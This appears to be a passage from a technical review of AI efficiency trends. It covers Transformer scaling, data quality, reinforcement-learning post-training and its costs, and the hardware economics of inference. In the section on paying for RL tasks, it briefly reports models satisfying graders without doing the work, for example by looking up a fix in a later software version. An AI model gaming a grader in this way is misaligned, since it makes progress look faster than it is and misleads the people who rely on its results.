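To look for the missing gains, the team trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 29-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ in the current version of the paper. The first version, from November 2025, reported 6.3-fold and 26-fold.

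The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale because its loss falls faster as compute increases. Above an assumed floor of 1.9, the Transformer's loss is proportional to C^−0.093 and the LSTM's to C^−0.067, where C is compute. Ten times the compute cuts the Transformer's loss above the floor by 19%, while the LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, times as much compute for the same cut. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's budget therefore multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. An early Transformer without the later refinements had a slope of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, and changing the optimiser also barely affected the slope. Of the inventions that the team tested directly, only the Transformer itself gave a gain that clearly depended on scale.

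Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to commercial levels of compute. In the first version of the paper, they went up to 10²³ FLOP, about the level of notable models in 2025, and estimated a total gain of over 20,000-fold. Later versions stop at 2023. The abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 gives a total of 6,930-fold. The current text gives 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 2.1-fold a year. In that 3,360-fold gain, the factors are 352 for the move from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 for Chinchilla rebalancing and 2.6 for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the rebalancing make up 88% of the gain.

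The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a comparison at 10²³ requires extrapolating by a factor of more than a million. With the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the 2023 total would be 485-fold if the gap between the two slopes were 25% smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. The researchers also acknowledge that the LSTM might scale better with the years of tuning that Transformers have had. The runs are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, but the size of that advantage at commercial scale remains very uncertain.

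### How an old invention can look like a new one

Suppose a method invented in 2020 is twice as efficient as its predecessor at 10²² FLOP, four times as efficient at 10²³ and eight times at 10²⁴. A developer adopts it in 2020 with a compute budget of 10²² FLOP, then increases its compute tenfold each year. Compared with the old method, its training is twice as efficient in 2020, four times in 2021 and eight times in 2022. This one invention, combined with growing compute, makes efficiency double every year, which could be mistaken for a series of new discoveries. A developer whose budget stayed at 10²² FLOP would see efficiency double in 2020 and then stay the same.

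The formula with the time term is open to this mistake because year and compute rise together and because it treats the benefit of any invention as a nearly fixed factor. It puts the Transformer's advantage at 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 352-fold at a similar amount of compute. If their estimate is even roughly right, the fit has attributed most of the Transformer's benefit to the time term.

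*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates the difference using figures from an earlier version of the paper. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every seven months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and nearly all of that gain came from the one-off switch to Transformers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the same idea. Its formula for capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the state of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms therefore help only until A reaches T, after which a developer needs more compute before further inventions can help.

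The efficiency gain from mixture-of-experts may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies, including *Towards Greater Leverage*, in which its advantage over dense models keeps growing with compute. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant twofold gain, so they may have understated how much of the progress depends on scale.

The best larger test so far is by Chen and colleagues. They trained Transformers with up to 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, over 10,000 times as much as Gundlach's LSTM runs, and worked out a separate training recipe for each design. Their most efficient design starts out shallow and adds layers partway through training. A standard Transformer needs 1.55 times as much compute to match it at 10²⁰ FLOP, and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The largest run used eight times as much compute as any run used to fit the loss curve, and its loss matched the curve's prediction.

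Design changes can therefore alter the slope at scales far above Gundlach's, which many researchers had doubted, but the effect is modest. Chen and colleagues project a 2.7-fold gain at 10²⁵ FLOP, which means the advantage grows by 10–15% with each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 140% for the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

Careful tuning can also make gains disappear. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares several designs, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. After the researchers tuned every design well, most differences on standard tests vanished, and some designs scored higher than their inventors had reported. Either the designs are about equally good, or standard tests can't distinguish them at this size. Both possibilities are reasons to distrust a gain measured at one scale against a poorly tuned baseline.

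### How much comes from better data

Chen and colleagues trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model that matched a 13-billion-parameter version of 2020's GPT-3 on a collection of benchmarks, using about a twentieth of the training compute. The new design accounts for a factor of about 1.8 in this reduction. The remaining factor of roughly 11 comes from other changes over those six years, likely including better training data.

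Forecasters call any improvement that compute can't explain "algorithmic progress". In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that the name is misleading because most of that improvement comes from better data. Epoch AI gives supporting evidence. Developers used to train on barely curated web pages, and now use heavily processed, often synthetic text aimed at particular tasks. They also spend heavily on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. The models' designs have changed less. At a tenfold gain each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet both are recognisably Transformers.

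That argument is indirect, but Patel and Han (2026) ran a controlled test of it in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The collections run from OpenWebText, which consists of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier filtered from a much larger web crawl. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and text with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, then compared them by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by prediction loss.

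At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 44-fold gain. But when Patel and Han changed both at once, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. In Gundlach's ablations, too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains.

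Both numbers could be different for large models. Many changes to model design keep very large runs stable or fit them into memory, which doesn't help a small run. Patel and Han think the main contribution of model research was to make bigger budgets usable. The results also depend on their choice of tests. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes scientific papers and computer code, scored worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in everyday English. They also didn't test synthetic text, which is central to Millidge's case.

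Data filtering may help less as training compute grows. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and applied five filters to it. The strictest kept 2.1% of the text. The unfiltered sample produced the worst models when compute was low, but the best when models had at least 330 million parameters and made enough passes through the text. Large models even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

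This effect also depends on scale, but in the opposite direction from the Transformer's. It should not matter much yet, because Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would overtake a filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 100,000 times the pre-training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Their experiments also concern developers who are short of text rather than compute. A developer who has only enough compute to train on a fraction of the web still does better by selecting good text.

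The evidence supports Millidge's view for small models on general-knowledge tests, where data has contributed more than design since 2019, but it doesn't show that data matters more in the largest runs. The two explanations can also overlap, since better data could make a scaling curve steeper.

### Choosing a yearly rate

| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
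| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Compute for a given loss | 2.7× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2023–2024 | Compute for a given benchmark score, shared progress only | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | 2023–2025 | Compute for a given score on an index, frontier models | 6× |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2023–2025 | Least compute for a given score on an index | 16–60× |
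| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Controlled runs, extrapolated along the historical growth in compute | 2.1× |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Controlled runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, recipes and data | 1.57× |

Anson Ho, the first author of two of these studies, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that software progress in all of training, including post-training, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He accepts that Whitfill's criticism could be devastating for his earlier estimate, but he still thinks progress is likely to be several-fold a year because different methods and individual comparisons support this. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with the same training compute, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

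Ho's figure is higher than most in the table because he allows for recent gains from post-training and synthetic data, which the older estimates largely miss. He admits that the known causes don't quite add up to his figure. Scale-dependent inventions accounted for a gain of only 2.23-fold a year in the version of Gundlach's paper that he had. They also can't explain why models improved so much in the year before he wrote, when training compute hardly grew. He considers better data the likelier reason.

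Some evidence points to a slower rate. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores that developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, a limit fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, which is hard to reconcile with tenfold progress a year. The limit kept rising in mathematical reasoning. Mertens and colleagues likewise found faster shared progress on a mathematics test than on MMLU-Pro, 11-fold against 7.5-fold over the same period. A high general rate may therefore depend heavily on the subjects that developers have worked on hardest.

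For pre-training alone, an efficiency gain of two- to threefold a year is a reasonable estimate for a developer whose compute grows at the historical pace of about fourfold a year. A developer who stays at 10¹⁹ FLOP should expect something closer to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured. The other figures don't measure progress in pre-training methods, since the 10-fold figure is a guess about all of training and the 16- to 60-fold figures describe how fast others can catch up with an existing capability.

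## Measuring gains from post-training

Anson Ho's best guess is that training as a whole becomes about 10 times more efficient each year, which is several times the rate that the evidence supports for pre-training alone. His figure includes post-training, but existing estimates don't fully capture the gains from that phase, so they can't be used to work out how much of the difference it explains. Developers seldom publish how much compute they use for post-training, and its methods help enormously on some tasks and not at all on others. Many of these methods also lead a model to write longer answers, so part of the compute they require is used later, in inference.

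### Imitation, then trial and error

A base model that attempts the same hard problem many times may get it right on some attempts. Post-training adjusts the model's parameters so that good answers come up more often. Supervised fine-tuning does this by training the model to imitate good answers. Barber and Denain (2026) interviewed 18 people in the industry for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments*, and report that fine-tuning is practical when a good answer is easy to produce but a reliable automatic grader is hard to build.

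Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards needs a grader but no answer to copy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the usual procedure, which runs like this for a single maths problem:

1. The model writes 16 answers. They differ because it picks each token partly at random.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. Suppose four answers are right, so the average reward is 0.25.
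3. The training software subtracts the average from each reward, which leaves 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one. Many recipes then divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, giving 1.73 and −0.58.
4. The software changes the parameters to make every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

The model then moves on to other problems and later returns to this one. If the 16 answers are all right or all wrong, every number in step 3 is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries. Khatri and colleagues dropped problems once the model got 90% of its attempts right, which improved the final result.

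Trial and error takes far more compute per problem than imitation. Fine-tuning the running example, a model with 100 billion parameters, on one 10,000-token answer takes 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Generating 16 such answers and training on them takes 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 21 times as much.

### What counted as post-training in 2023

Before reasoning models existed, Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a model after pre-training and sorted them into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that split a task among several calls to the model), choosing among candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Many of these methods improved the model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would have, at under 1% of its cost.

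| Technique | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, which uses a calculator and search engine | Tools | Over 20 | 0.1% | 1× |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Prompting | Over 26 on one benchmark | None | 5–50× |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Prompting | Over 9 | None | 10× |
| LATS, a coding agent | Scaffolding | Over 10 | None | About 80× |
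| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Choosing answers | Over 26 in maths | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text | Data | Over 67 in maths | 10% | 1× |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | Data | About 10 | 2.5% | 1× |

Most of these gains are lower bounds. For instance, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that can use tools such as a calculator, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was at least 20-fold. However, a calculator is unlikely to help with anything but arithmetic, whereas 20 times more pre-training would improve nearly everything.

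The survey's label covers anything added after pre-training, so it includes both further training and methods applied at inference. Prompting, scaffolding and choosing among answers leave the main model's parameters unchanged and act at inference, so they need little or no one-time compute but a lot of compute whenever the model runs. Tool use involves both phases, because the model learns to call tools through fine-tuning but calls them at inference. Of the five kinds of enhancement, only better data works purely through further training, and developers often combine even that with inference methods. Adding voting among many answers to the model trained on cleaned text raised the lower bound on its gain in maths from 67 to 2,000, but inference took at least 64 times as much compute.

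Davidson and colleagues took their results from papers that each tested one technique, and ran no experiments themselves. They had little evidence on how the gains combine or change with scale, so the gains in the column shouldn't be multiplied together.

### The gain from reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Ho and Berg, 2025) estimates how much more pre-training would have produced the same improvement as this training. Ho and Berg plotted the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pre-training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. They used the curve to calculate o1's compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o, the model it probably started from.

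On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the estimated gain was about 9. Repeating the exercise on two mathematics benchmarks and with other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, gave results from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they started from.

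The gain was broad but uneven. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch's collection showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points. Competition mathematics improved most. Creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken hardly improved, perhaps because developers had put less effort into them and because a program can't easily grade a story. Benchmarks tend to have clear right answers, which reinforcement learning also needs, so the share of everyday work that saw no improvement could be well above 10%.

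Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effects of training and longer thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made this possible because users can switch its extended thinking off. They attributed the gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking to training, and the further gain from switching extended thinking on to longer thinking. Each contributed about half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain would mean a factor of about 3.2 from each.

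This split assumes that 3.7 Sonnet differs from 3.5 Sonnet only in its reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed. Any other improvement in the newer model would be counted as a gain from reasoning training. The split also assumes that switching off extended thinking removes the effect of longer answers. In Ho and Berg's own token counts, however, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking off.

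*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), by the University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, gives a way to judge how much those extra tokens matter. Ord finds that a reasoning model typically goes from 20% to 80% on a competition-maths test when it uses 100 times as many tokens, or 30 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, two to three times as many tokens would add 9 to 14 points even if the model itself did not improve. Ord also plotted Epoch's scores for the two Claude models against answer length and found that 3.5 Sonnet fell only slightly below the line through 3.7 Sonnet's results. Most of the improvement between the two models came with answers up to about 30 times as long.

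At equal answer length, then, training contributed less than half of the gain. But the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, because it had not learned to reason at that length. The whole gain therefore depended on the training, even though users pay for most of the gain at inference. Any percentage split hides this dependence, and the cost of the improvement includes both training and inference.

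### From 1% of pre-training to more than all of it

Developers at first used little compute for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the chip time for pre-training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* had estimated that reinforcement learning for the finished model, R1, took 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 20% of pre-training. That looks too high, because DeepSeek's chips could do at most 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 100,000 hours at 16-bit precision, and Epoch AI assumes in later work that reinforcement learning uses just 5–20% of a chip's peak speed. On that assumption, R1-Zero took 2–7 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 1–2% of pre-training. R1 went through further stages, but they would have to be many times larger to account for the difference.

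Some reasoning models needed even less. Reinforcement learning for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pre-training, and for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra the figure was under 1%. Both models were first trained to imitate reasoning written by other companies' models, so these figures leave out much of the compute used to develop those skills in the first place.

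Compute for reinforcement learning grew very quickly at the frontier. OpenAI used ten times as much for o3 as for o1, which had come out four months earlier. Epoch AI calculated in May 2025 that at this pace reinforcement learning would catch up with the rest of training within about a year, and would then have to slow to the growth rate of total training compute, around fourfold a year. Two months later, xAI published a chart suggesting that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had taken about as much compute as its pre-training. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold on an unchanged base model, until post-training had used more compute than the base model's pre-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a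 smaller model.

The rule that post-training costs under 1% of pre-training is out of date for leading models. A FLOP of reinforcement learning also costs more than a FLOP of pre-training, for which Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed. At the midpoints of the ranges for the two kinds of training, reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time for the same number of FLOP.

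### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Ord expects poor returns from further growth because reinforcement learning provides far less information per token than pre-training (*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, and even after a model has become good at predicting text, each token in pre-training still provides about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single pass or fail, which provides at most 1 bit. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token, tens of thousands of times less than in pre-training. For long software tasks that take a million tokens, the ratio is in the millions.

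An attempt yields at most one bit of information on average, when the model solves the task half the time. The average falls to 0.14 bits on a task it solves 2% of the time. Step 4 of the procedure above has the same weakness, since it gives every token in a right answer the same credit, including those in a false start that the model later corrected.

Ord warns against relying too heavily on this calculation. It gives an upper limit on what a model could learn, and much of what pre-training teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, is of little use. Developers can also give credit for partial success. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes right-or-wrong rewards as taking little compute but being weak. Grading intermediate steps gives the model more to learn from, but using another model to grade them also takes inference compute.

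His second argument uses charts that OpenAI published when it launched o1. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rising with both inference compute and reinforcement learning compute. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half the first, so going from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Later models fit the pattern. With about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 needed a third as many tokens to reach the same score.

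Ord then converts this into pre-training. Earlier studies, one of them on board games, suggest that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more training. Combining the two relationships, he arrives at a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning for the same benefit as 100 times more pre-training. A tenfold increase would then be worth a factor of about 2.2 in pre-training compute. What it costs depends on how much reinforcement learning the developer already does:

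| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training compute | Total training compute after a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× |
| 10% | 1.8× |
| 100% | 5.5× |

When reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute, expanding it gives the same benefit as 2.2 times as much pre-training and raises total compute by 9%. When it starts at 100%, the same benefit takes 5.5 times as much total compute. On these numbers, expanding pre-training becomes the more efficient choice once reinforcement learning exceeds roughly an eighth of pre-training compute.

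Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data are too sparse to support such precise estimates. Ord read his slopes off a few points on company charts, and OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the budget. Better methods can also make the slope steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a newer recipe called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, though the experiments used far less compute than OpenAI did. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that the gains come largely through longer outputs, but expects the resulting inference costs to fall quickly as cheaper models catch up.

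Doubling the slope makes a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute worth a 4.6-fold increase in pre-training compute, instead of 2.2-fold. The threshold then rises from an eighth of pre-training compute to about two fifths. But a developer that already spends as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training would still need 5.5 times as much total compute for that gain. A steeper slope therefore delays the end of compute-efficient scaling but doesn't prevent it, as long as the straight-line trends on the charts continue.

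Khatri and colleagues have the best public evidence on whether they do. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours training models on mathematics problems and fitted the results with this formula:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

- R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, and R₀ is the share before reinforcement learning.
- C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning.
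- A is the ceiling, the success rate that the recipe approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

With B = 2, about the value for ScaleRL, the model has made 90% of its total gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. After that, more compute adds almost nothing unless the ceiling rises. When fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of the largest run, the formula closely matched the results at 100,000.

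The ceiling depends on the model, recipe and set of problems. In one test, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers also raised it, although progress was slower at first. A larger model surpassed the final result of an 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. All these runs repeatedly used the same roughly 53,000 problems, so gains might not level off so soon for a developer with a steady supply of new ones.

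Ceilings make efficiency gains harder to measure. Changing how the chips share the work let the model reach almost the same ceiling with less compute, and an ordinary multiplier describes that gain well. But the lower-precision recipe has a ceiling of 0.52, so no amount of compute would bring it to a success rate of 0.55, and the gain from higher precision has no finite multiplier at that target.

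### Paying for tasks

More reinforcement learning also requires more tasks for models to practise on. A task consists of an instruction and a grader, and often comes with an environment, such as a software project or a working copy of a website. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack around $300,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) reports that by February 2026, nearly half of the new model-training projects at Scale AI, a large data supplier, involved environments.

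Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should pay even more for tasks. They assumed 64 attempts per task, 500,000 tokens per attempt and a price of $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 of compute per task in each training run. A developer who uses the task in five runs spends $2,400, and a badly made $100 task would waste most of it. All three work at Mechanize, which sells such tasks. The $15 is what customers paid for Grok 4's output, so it includes xAI's margin. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year, and at the 100,000 they reported as typical in mid-2025, the total for five runs is $480.

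None of this spending appears in a count of FLOP. Ten thousand tasks at $1,000 each cost $10 million, more than three times the chip cost of training Olmo 3, yet a compute-equivalent gain would include the resulting improvement but not this cost. However, developers can reuse the tasks without paying for them again. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites and reuses them for later models.

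Poor tasks can also make progress look faster than it is. Models sometimes satisfy the grader without doing the work, for instance by looking up the fix in a later version of the software they are supposed to repair. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such cheating as the most important mark of a task's quality.

### Why there is no yearly rate

Calculating a yearly rate for post-training gains would require models from several years with known post-training compute, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that too little of this information is public. The only annual figure Ho found there was a threefold gain, from Anthropic's safety policy, which describes it as an informal estimate and gives no reasoning. Ho and Berg's tenfold gain comes from a single change, the arrival of reasoning models. Treating it as a yearly rate would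 imply that an equally important change happens every year.

A small model with post-training can match a larger one without it, and the difference in compute is a real saving. Some people still doubt that efficiency is the right measure, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts reinforcement learning among the changes that matter but can't really be quantified this way. That goes too far, but the size of the saving depends so much on the task that a single number means little unless the task is given with it.

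The boundary between the phases has also become less clear because developers now feed successful attempts from reinforcement learning back into earlier stages of training. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* suggests that this explains why the version of Grok 3 without reasoning did well on a mathematics competition. If so, comparing that version with the reasoning version would understate what reinforcement learning contributed. Estimates based on finished models, such as the 16- to 60-fold gain in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, avoid this problem only by combining the gains from all phases.

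Gains from post-training are easier to measure when the base model is held fixed, and Cursor has come close to doing this in public. It built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Composer 2.5 scored higher. But Cursor also used more training, harder tasks and new learning methods for Composer 2.5, so the comparison gives no efficiency multiplier. A result from one base model also may not carry over to another. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that a base model with lower prediction loss does better after reinforcement learning.

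Work in 2026 has not filled the gap. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings change predictably with compute, but it doesn't track methods over time. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli takes his rate of efficiency progress from earlier studies, notes that their estimates differ by a factor of ten, and calls for better data on frontier models. Epoch AI's list of research on software progress includes no later estimate for post-training.

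The comparison by Khatri and colleagues comes closest to a proper test. They ran four published recipes, including those of DeepSeek and MiniMax, alongside their own, but all of those recipes date from about the same year. Estimating a yearly rate would require applying recipes from several years to one base model, with the same tasks and the same limit on answer length, much as Patel and Han did for pre-training.

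## Measuring the falling cost of running a model

Reasoning models generate many more tokens per answer than earlier models, but the cost of each token has fallen. Operators have found ways to run a given model more cheaply, chips have improved, and small models now match much larger ones from a year or two earlier. The prices customers pay reflect these changes and shifts in profit margins. Estimates of how fast those prices fall range from about fivefold to 900-fold a year.

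### Why generation waits for memory

A chip stores a model's parameters in memory and must move them to its arithmetic units to use them. It repeats this transfer for every token of an answer, because the model can't start on a token until it has generated the previous one.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives specifications for the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack of 72 chips. Each chip's share is 186 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at 8 terabytes a second, and 10¹⁶ four-bit operations a second. Suppose one chip holds the running example, a model with 100 billion parameters, at four bits (half a byte) per parameter. Each token then requires:

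- Moving the parameters: 50 gigabytes at 8 terabytes a second takes 6.25 milliseconds.
- Arithmetic: 2 × 10¹¹ operations take 0.02 milliseconds.

Reading the memory takes about 310 times as long as the arithmetic, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Doubling their speed would barely help, while doubling the memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip reads its memory) would nearly double the speed of the answer. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the model, since both times grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

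Reading a request takes only one pass. For 8,000 tokens, the transfer still takes 6.25 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes 160 milliseconds, so the arithmetic determines how long reading takes. A FLOP count therefore predicts the cost of reading fairly well but the cost of writing badly.

### Batching users together

Once the parameters have reached the arithmetic units, the chip can use them for many people's answers at once. With 100 users, the running example still needs one 6.25-millisecond transfer per step and only 2 milliseconds of arithmetic, but each step produces 100 tokens instead of one, so the cost per token falls almost 100-fold. At about 310 users the arithmetic takes as long as the transfer, and beyond that a bigger batch makes everyone wait longer without lowering the cost per token.

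Epoch AI worked this out in more detail for Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot that has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. For requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a full rack needs about this long to serve a batch of B users:

time = the larger of 1.5B and 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

The first term is the time spent on arithmetic. The second is the time spent on memory traffic, including 869 milliseconds to move the parameters, regardless of batch size. The formula assumes that operators use chunked prefill, a common technique in which idle arithmetic units process the input of new requests while other users' answers wait on memory.

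| Users in the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 330 |

Batching 870 users together instead of 10 cuts the cost per token 58-fold and makes each answer about a third slower. Increasing the batch to 2,000 users doesn't reduce the cost further. With requests of 25,000 tokens, adding users stops reducing the cost at only about 130, because attention needs more arithmetic for longer text.

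Real systems are slower than this. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. Its estimate of the rack's best speed, including the methods described below, fell from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

### Storing past attention results

Attention uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value, which don't change once the model has calculated them. The key-value cache stores them for reuse. Without it, a model writing 1,000 tokens after an 8,000-token request would process an average of 8,500 tokens per step, or 8.5 million in total instead of 9,000.

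The price of this saving is memory. In the original attention design, each layer has many heads, which run attention in parallel with their own keys and values, so:

cache per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The factor of 2 covers the key and the value. The model in the running example could plausibly have 80 layers, with 80 heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At one byte per number, the cache takes 2 × 80 × 80 × 128 × 1 = 1.64 million bytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for an 8,000-token conversation.

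The chip has 136 gigabytes left after storing the parameters, which is enough for ten such conversations. Keeping the arithmetic units busy would take 310 users. The chip also has to read each user's cache at every step. With ten users, it reads 131 gigabytes of cache and 50 gigabytes of parameters per step, and generates about 440 tokens a second in total.

Grouped-query attention shrinks the cache by letting several heads share one set of keys and values. If ten heads share a set in the running example, each conversation takes 1.3 gigabytes and about 100 fit on the chip. A step still takes about 23 milliseconds but produces ten times as many tokens. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, an early version from 2019 made long texts practical but reduced quality somewhat, and later designs recovered most of the loss. Byrnes considers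 this line of work very important but found no good way to quantify it.

Kimi K2.6 uses a later design, multi-head latent attention, which stores one short compressed list per token instead of separate keys and values for every head. Its cache for 8,000 tokens is about 280 megabytes, or 35,000 bytes per token. This is about 1/47 the size of the running example's cache, although Kimi has ten times as many parameters. Working with the compressed list takes three to four times as much attention arithmetic during generation, but this is usually worthwhile because the chip has spare arithmetic capacity.

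Other designs store less by skipping some of the earlier text, as most of Olmo 3's layers do, or by compressing the record of it, as DeepSeek's V4-Pro does. Companies with closed models seldom describe their designs, but response times reveal some of the differences. In one test listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the wait before the first token grew with the square of the request's length for two GPT-5.6 models, and nearly in proportion to length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

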